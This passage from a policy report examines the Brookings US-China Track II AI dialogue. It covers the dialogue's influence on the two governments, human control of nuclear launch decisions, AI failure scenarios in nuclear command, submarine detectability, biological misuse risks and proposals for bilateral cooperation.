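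At an earlier Brookings discussion, on 6 October, Kyle Chan of the China center said he hoped the November meeting would lead to regular talks and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought both were feasible and suggested that the two countries start by sharing limited information about selected incidents. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was a suitable model yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred standards and guidelines.

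### Influence on the two governments

Brookings' participants have suggested that their work influenced Presidents Biden and Xi. Kahl told the January 2025 audience that the dialogue had found agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that he was "proud to say" the two presidents had since endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the presidents' agreement to the glossary. This is hard to believe because Brookings' glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

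Kahl's version is more plausible. The experts' position was public seven months before the presidents' statement, and it could have reached the presidents through officials, since Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. But this shows only that officials could have used the experts' work. The people claiming influence are participants and a funder, who have reason to think well of the project. Two governments that feared an accidental nuclear war could also have reached the same principle without the experts.

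The Geneva talks of 2024 are evidence that the dialogue did not strongly influence officials. Hass and Kahl had published a detailed agenda a few weeks earlier, and the experts had already met nine times. If officials had been relying on that work, they should at least have arrived with similar expectations, but according to Hass they did not.

The timing is also weak evidence that the dialogue led to the AI incident channel. Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents before the Beijing summit, and the governments agreed on a channel four months after the summit. But the United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline in 1963, so officials did not need a Track II dialogue to think of one.

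The dialogue's effects on researchers are better documented. It produced definitions of about 35 terms that anyone can compare, and members of the two teams have written together on military AI. CISS built up a group of specialists in a field that was new to it and began similar talks with think tanks in Europe and Southeast Asia. These effects do not by themselves show that the dialogue affected a government.

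Hass says he has met scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government, partly because the participants make no decisions. Edelman concedes this and says a Track II dialogue can never have more access than official talks, though it may produce better ideas. Chan thinks official talks matter even when they achieve little, because they show that China's leaders have approved the subject, an approval that unofficial experts cannot give.

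The Chinese participants are also less independent of their government than the Americans are. In September 2021, CISS invited experts from two Chinese military universities and a research center of a state defence electronics company to a seminar on the terms and scenarios used in discussions of AI and security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security* (2021). The American team has close ties to government too, and Kahl had recently run policy at the Pentagon. But Hass can publicly call his own government's diplomacy shambolic, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese member saying that about Beijing's. The Chinese experts' ties to the state make their statements less useful as independent opinion but perhaps more useful as a guide to what Beijing would accept, which is much of what the Americans want to know.

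The last doubt is that the two sides are talking for the sake of talking. Edelman says nobody wants that, and Xiao admits that tension between the countries has limited what they achieved. Hass replies that progress is "very jagged", since some meetings seem to go nowhere and others bring a sudden advance. He may well be right, but the same argument could be used to excuse any number of fruitless meetings. The glossaries are better evidence that the talks are useful, because an official preparing for the next round can look up a word in both and see where the two sides will misunderstand each other.

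## Brookings' work on AI with nuclear and biological risk

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn of an attack, carry orders and control nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) expected the United States, Russia and China all to explore using AI in NC3. AI could enter NC3 at four points, and an error at each would mislead a decision-maker in a different way.

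| Step | What AI might do | What an error could lead someone to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite and radar data | That an attack has begun when it hasn't, or the reverse |
| Analysis | Combine many reports into a picture of what the rival is doing | That a military exercise is preparation for war |
| Advice | Compare possible responses and rank them | That striking at once is the safest choice |
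| Transmission | Route orders and check that they are genuine | That forces have stood down when the order never arrived |

An early error is hard to catch later because each step uses the results of the one before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The system had no modern AI, but software that gave him only a conclusion and a confidence score could have hidden the number of missiles, which was what made him doubt the warning.

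AI might also catch such a mistake, for example by comparing satellite data with radar data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that most writing on the subject is negative, mainly because of fear of accidental escalation. It argues that this fear is justified but is only a small part of what analysts should discuss.

### The promise of human control

In *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings in January 2024, Ryan Hass and Graham Webster suggested that the two governments seek an early success by reaching a common understanding that only people can decide to launch nuclear weapons. They thought it unrealistic to ask either country to give up military AI, since both armed forces already used it in autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis. They wanted the governments to agree on how rigorously to test such systems before using them. They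 advised officials to leave US chip export controls and Chinese domestic surveillance out of the talks because the talks could not settle either dispute.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made the same suggestion about nuclear weapons. He called it "meaningful symbolism" that would not require a huge sacrifice, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024).

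Ten months after the roadmap, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this was a joint declaration, not a formal agreement. Neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's.

The presidents did not define "control" or say where a decision begins. Their words cover the choice to launch, but it is unclear whether they cover the warning, analysis and advice that lead up to it. A president who has ten minutes to decide and approves whatever a computer recommends could claim to have kept the promise.

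Sun Chenghao of CISS raises this problem in his reply to Sisson, which is part of the paper on military AI by members of both delegations. He warns that people in such systems often provide only "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and he wants governments to be able to show that their control is real. For nuclear command, he would accept either a system that waits for a person's approval or one that a person supervises and can stop. Supervision would be weaker than what Biden and Xi affirmed if it means that the system may act unless someone intervenes.

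### How a technical failure could become a crisis

Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure or with a government's use of AI, whether deliberate or accidental. Technical failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors hidden inside a model that nobody fully understands, and signals distorted by the natural world, as in Petrov's case.

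One of Sun's examples is a missile-defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat. He mentions it only briefly, but it is easy to follow through Sisson's phases:

- **Initiation:** The AI model has a fault, perhaps because its training data did not include this type of missile.
- **Action:** The system does not fire.
- **Effect:** The missile destroys an air base and kills people nearby.
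- **Response:** The government has to work out why its defences failed and what to do next.

The response is the most dangerous phase. Commanders may be unable to tell an accidental fault from a cyberattack that blinded the system. Leaders who suspect a cyberattack will probably expect more missiles and may fear for their nuclear forces. They also may not know whether the next missile is nuclear because, as Sun points out, many missiles and bombers can deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons. They could then order a nuclear strike because of a software fault. The promise of human control would not prevent this, since a person would have made every decision.

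Governments cannot prepare for every such failure at once, so Sisson offers three ways to set priorities. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by the seriousness of its effects, count the scenarios in which each kind of system might fail, or start with the systems closest to use. The first method is the most familiar but is little help with nuclear weapons. If a nuclear failure would do a million times as much harm as a drone accident, it should come first unless it is more than a million times less likely, and nobody has the data to say whether it is. Sisson concedes that there is no basis for trusting one method more than the others. Sun would start with the systems closest to use while watching for sudden advances in less mature ones. This seems sensible because officials can at least find out what their own forces are about to deploy.

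In the same paper, Colin Kahl makes more practical suggestions. He proposes that the two countries exchange their principles for testing military AI, without sharing code, and agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects. In the missile-defence case, the attacked government could ask whether its rival had interfered with the system. It would need to know that the answer was genuine, so Kahl wants both sides to agree on ways to verify voice and text messages and to promise not to fake official communications with AI.

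He would also add to the Biden-Xi statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3. Each government has a good reason to keep such a pledge in peacetime, because a rival that loses its warning systems may assume that an attack has begun. Each would be more tempted to break it in a war. The pledge also wouldn't cover hacking done without AI, and the victim might be unable to tell whether AI had been used.

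### Why verification is hard

Kahl argues that any agreement on military AI would be hard to check because the same software can serve civilian and military purposes, and a drone or satellite with AI looks much like one without it. Inspectors cannot count algorithms in satellite photographs the way they count missile silos. To prove that no AI was involved in launch decisions, a government would have to show its rival some of its most secret software, which could help the rival disable it. Engineers could also change the software after the inspectors left.

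At Brookings' event in January 2025, Lu Chuanying of the Chinese team cited cybersecurity as a warning. He said governments had spent a long time on norms for responsible behaviour online but lacked the technology to verify compliance, so they ended up accusing each other of violations. He thought AI safety was a better starting point because it is more technical and no country wants to lose control of its systems.

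In his essay for the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun returns to what the presidents left open. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both countries should also weigh AI's possible benefits. He proposes that they divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into the steps by which forces deploy and leaders decide, identify the risks of each step, and agree on red lines.

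Sun does not list the red lines. One for warning systems might allow AI to sort satellite data but require a human analyst to check a second, independent sensor before an alert reaches the president. Another, for transmitting orders, might forbid software to send a launch order that no person has given. Compliance with such rules would be no easier to inspect than compliance with the Biden-Xi statement, but the rules would give each country's engineers and officers something definite to follow.

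Sun would also like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and he suggests that unofficial experts discuss extending it to other strategic weapons. The term "red line" may also need a glossary entry, because Sun applies it to military uses of AI that countries should forbid, while his colleague Xiao Qian, in the joint paper, applies it to sensitive subjects on which the two countries cannot cooperate.

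### Submarines and time to check a warning

Human control is more useful when people have time to exercise it. A leader who fears losing every nuclear weapon in a first strike has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If some of the missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is false. Sisson (2021) explained that deterrence depends on each side believing that both could still retaliate after a first strike. AI that made submarines easy to find would undermine that belief.

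Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that AI has not made the seas transparent. The laws of physics keep them far from transparent "for now", according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026). On land and in the air, armed forces can link sensors and weapons in AI-driven "kill webs" that quickly find and attack targets. Physics sharply limits such networks underwater, so Jones and Victor expect stealth to matter more than connections there, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

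Seawater blocks most radio signals, and sound carries much less data than radio. An underwater drone that detected a submarine would therefore have trouble sending the submarine's position to a distant commander. Jones also told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that crossing an ocean uses up a drone's energy and computing power.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, supports their conclusion. He examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found a real but incremental improvement only in AI that processes passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can currently survive, but this finding does not reassure countries whose submarines are already easy to hear.

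Other analysts expect faster change. *AI, drone ships and new sensors could leave submarines*, from City St George's, a London university, predicts that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute told O'Connor that growing fleets of underwater drones would make the seabed more transparent over time. Horowitz (2026) testified that China wants to use new technology against American submarines but does not yet have the capacity.

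Sanchez's review is the better guide to the next few years, because he assessed the technologies one by one. It is less useful for submarines now under construction, which will serve for decades. The AI company OpenAI describes a world in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. At that rate, the decade to 2040 would bring a century's worth of progress. This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but it is a reason to take the "for now" in Jones and Victor's argument seriously. While submarines remain hidden, their owners risk little by requiring someone to check a warning before acting on it.

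### Biological risk

Biological risk calls for different measures than nuclear risk, partly because a hidden submarine can deter a government but not a terrorist group with no territory to lose. AI is speeding up research in medicine and biology, but Xiao Qian warns in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that it could also lower the technical barriers to misuse. Small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. A capable AI model could make up for some of an attacker's lack of training, though the attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

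Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that both governments share this worry. Both countries could be victims of such an attack, and neither would gain from a terrorist group's success. They build the leading AI models, so they can do more than others to prevent misuse, and they could start without revealing anything about their own nuclear forces. But Edelman thought it was a "tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive.

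Brookings' writing on AI and China covers biology in less depth than nuclear weapons. In the paper on military AI, Kahl covers biological weapons and cyberattacks by non-state actors in one sentence. The January 2024 roadmap mentions disease only as a subject on which the two countries might share data. Sisson traces a military crisis from its cause to each government's response, but neither these texts nor the two 2026 Brookings articles on US-China cooperation do the same for a biological emergency.

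Kyle Chan makes the most concrete proposals. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Hass and Chan discuss non-binding guidelines for advanced models, including limits on help with biology that could cause harm. Common guidelines would make it harder to practice "safety arbitrage", which means switching to a more permissive model from the other country after one model refuses a request. Chan also wants the two governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people used and their apparent goals.

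His guidelines would work best for models that companies run on their own computers. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive biology queries. But almost all Chinese models are open source, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved problem and want the United States and China to work on it together. They oppose any American pressure on China to restrict these models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

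### What cooperation should aim for

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official talks to stay modest. Technical experts from the American and Chinese governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for a few dangers, including cyberattacks, help with weapons and serious errors in critical infrastructure. They would not bargain or aim for a treaty, or even shared norms. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 Geneva talks went wrong because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

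The plan's main attraction is that neither country makes any promises, so there are none to verify. Competition is not much of an obstacle either, because each country can withhold whatever might help its rival. But the plan works only where each country would act on its own anyway. It could spread a good test for biological misuse, since both countries have their own reasons to run one. It would do much less about the arms race in which each military neglects safety for fear of falling behind, which worried Meserole when the dialogue began and now worries Chan.

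MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. Such agreements could slow the race directly, but they depend most on verification, because neither side will hold back for long if it suspects the other of cheating. China would also have reason to distrust limits proposed by the country in the lead. McGuire wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead, and although he would keep them out of the safety talks, Chinese negotiators will probably still have them in mind.

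Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, prefers crisis management, with agreed red lines on subjects such as biosecurity, cyber operations and military escalation. Some red lines would be easier to check than others. Outsiders can test whether a public model refuses dangerous biology questions, but they may not learn that a navy has let software decide when to fire until after the software has fired a weapon. Crisis management requires less verification, because a government whose drone has strayed has a selfish reason to call its rival before the rival retaliates. The government would still limit what it says, because a full explanation might reveal a weakness in the drone to its competitor.

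Chan's position is between these proposals. His guidelines go further than MacCarthy and Schonander would like, and he also wants an emergency hotline, but he doubts that either country would now accept binding limits on its military AI. Past experience gives his approach some support. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They recommend setting up channels for discussing AI before a crisis occurs.

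The two governments have so far chosen the less demanding options. The AI incident channel resembles Chan and Triolo's proposal, and Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to MacCarthy and Schonander's. Neither measure would limit the capabilities of the models the two countries build.
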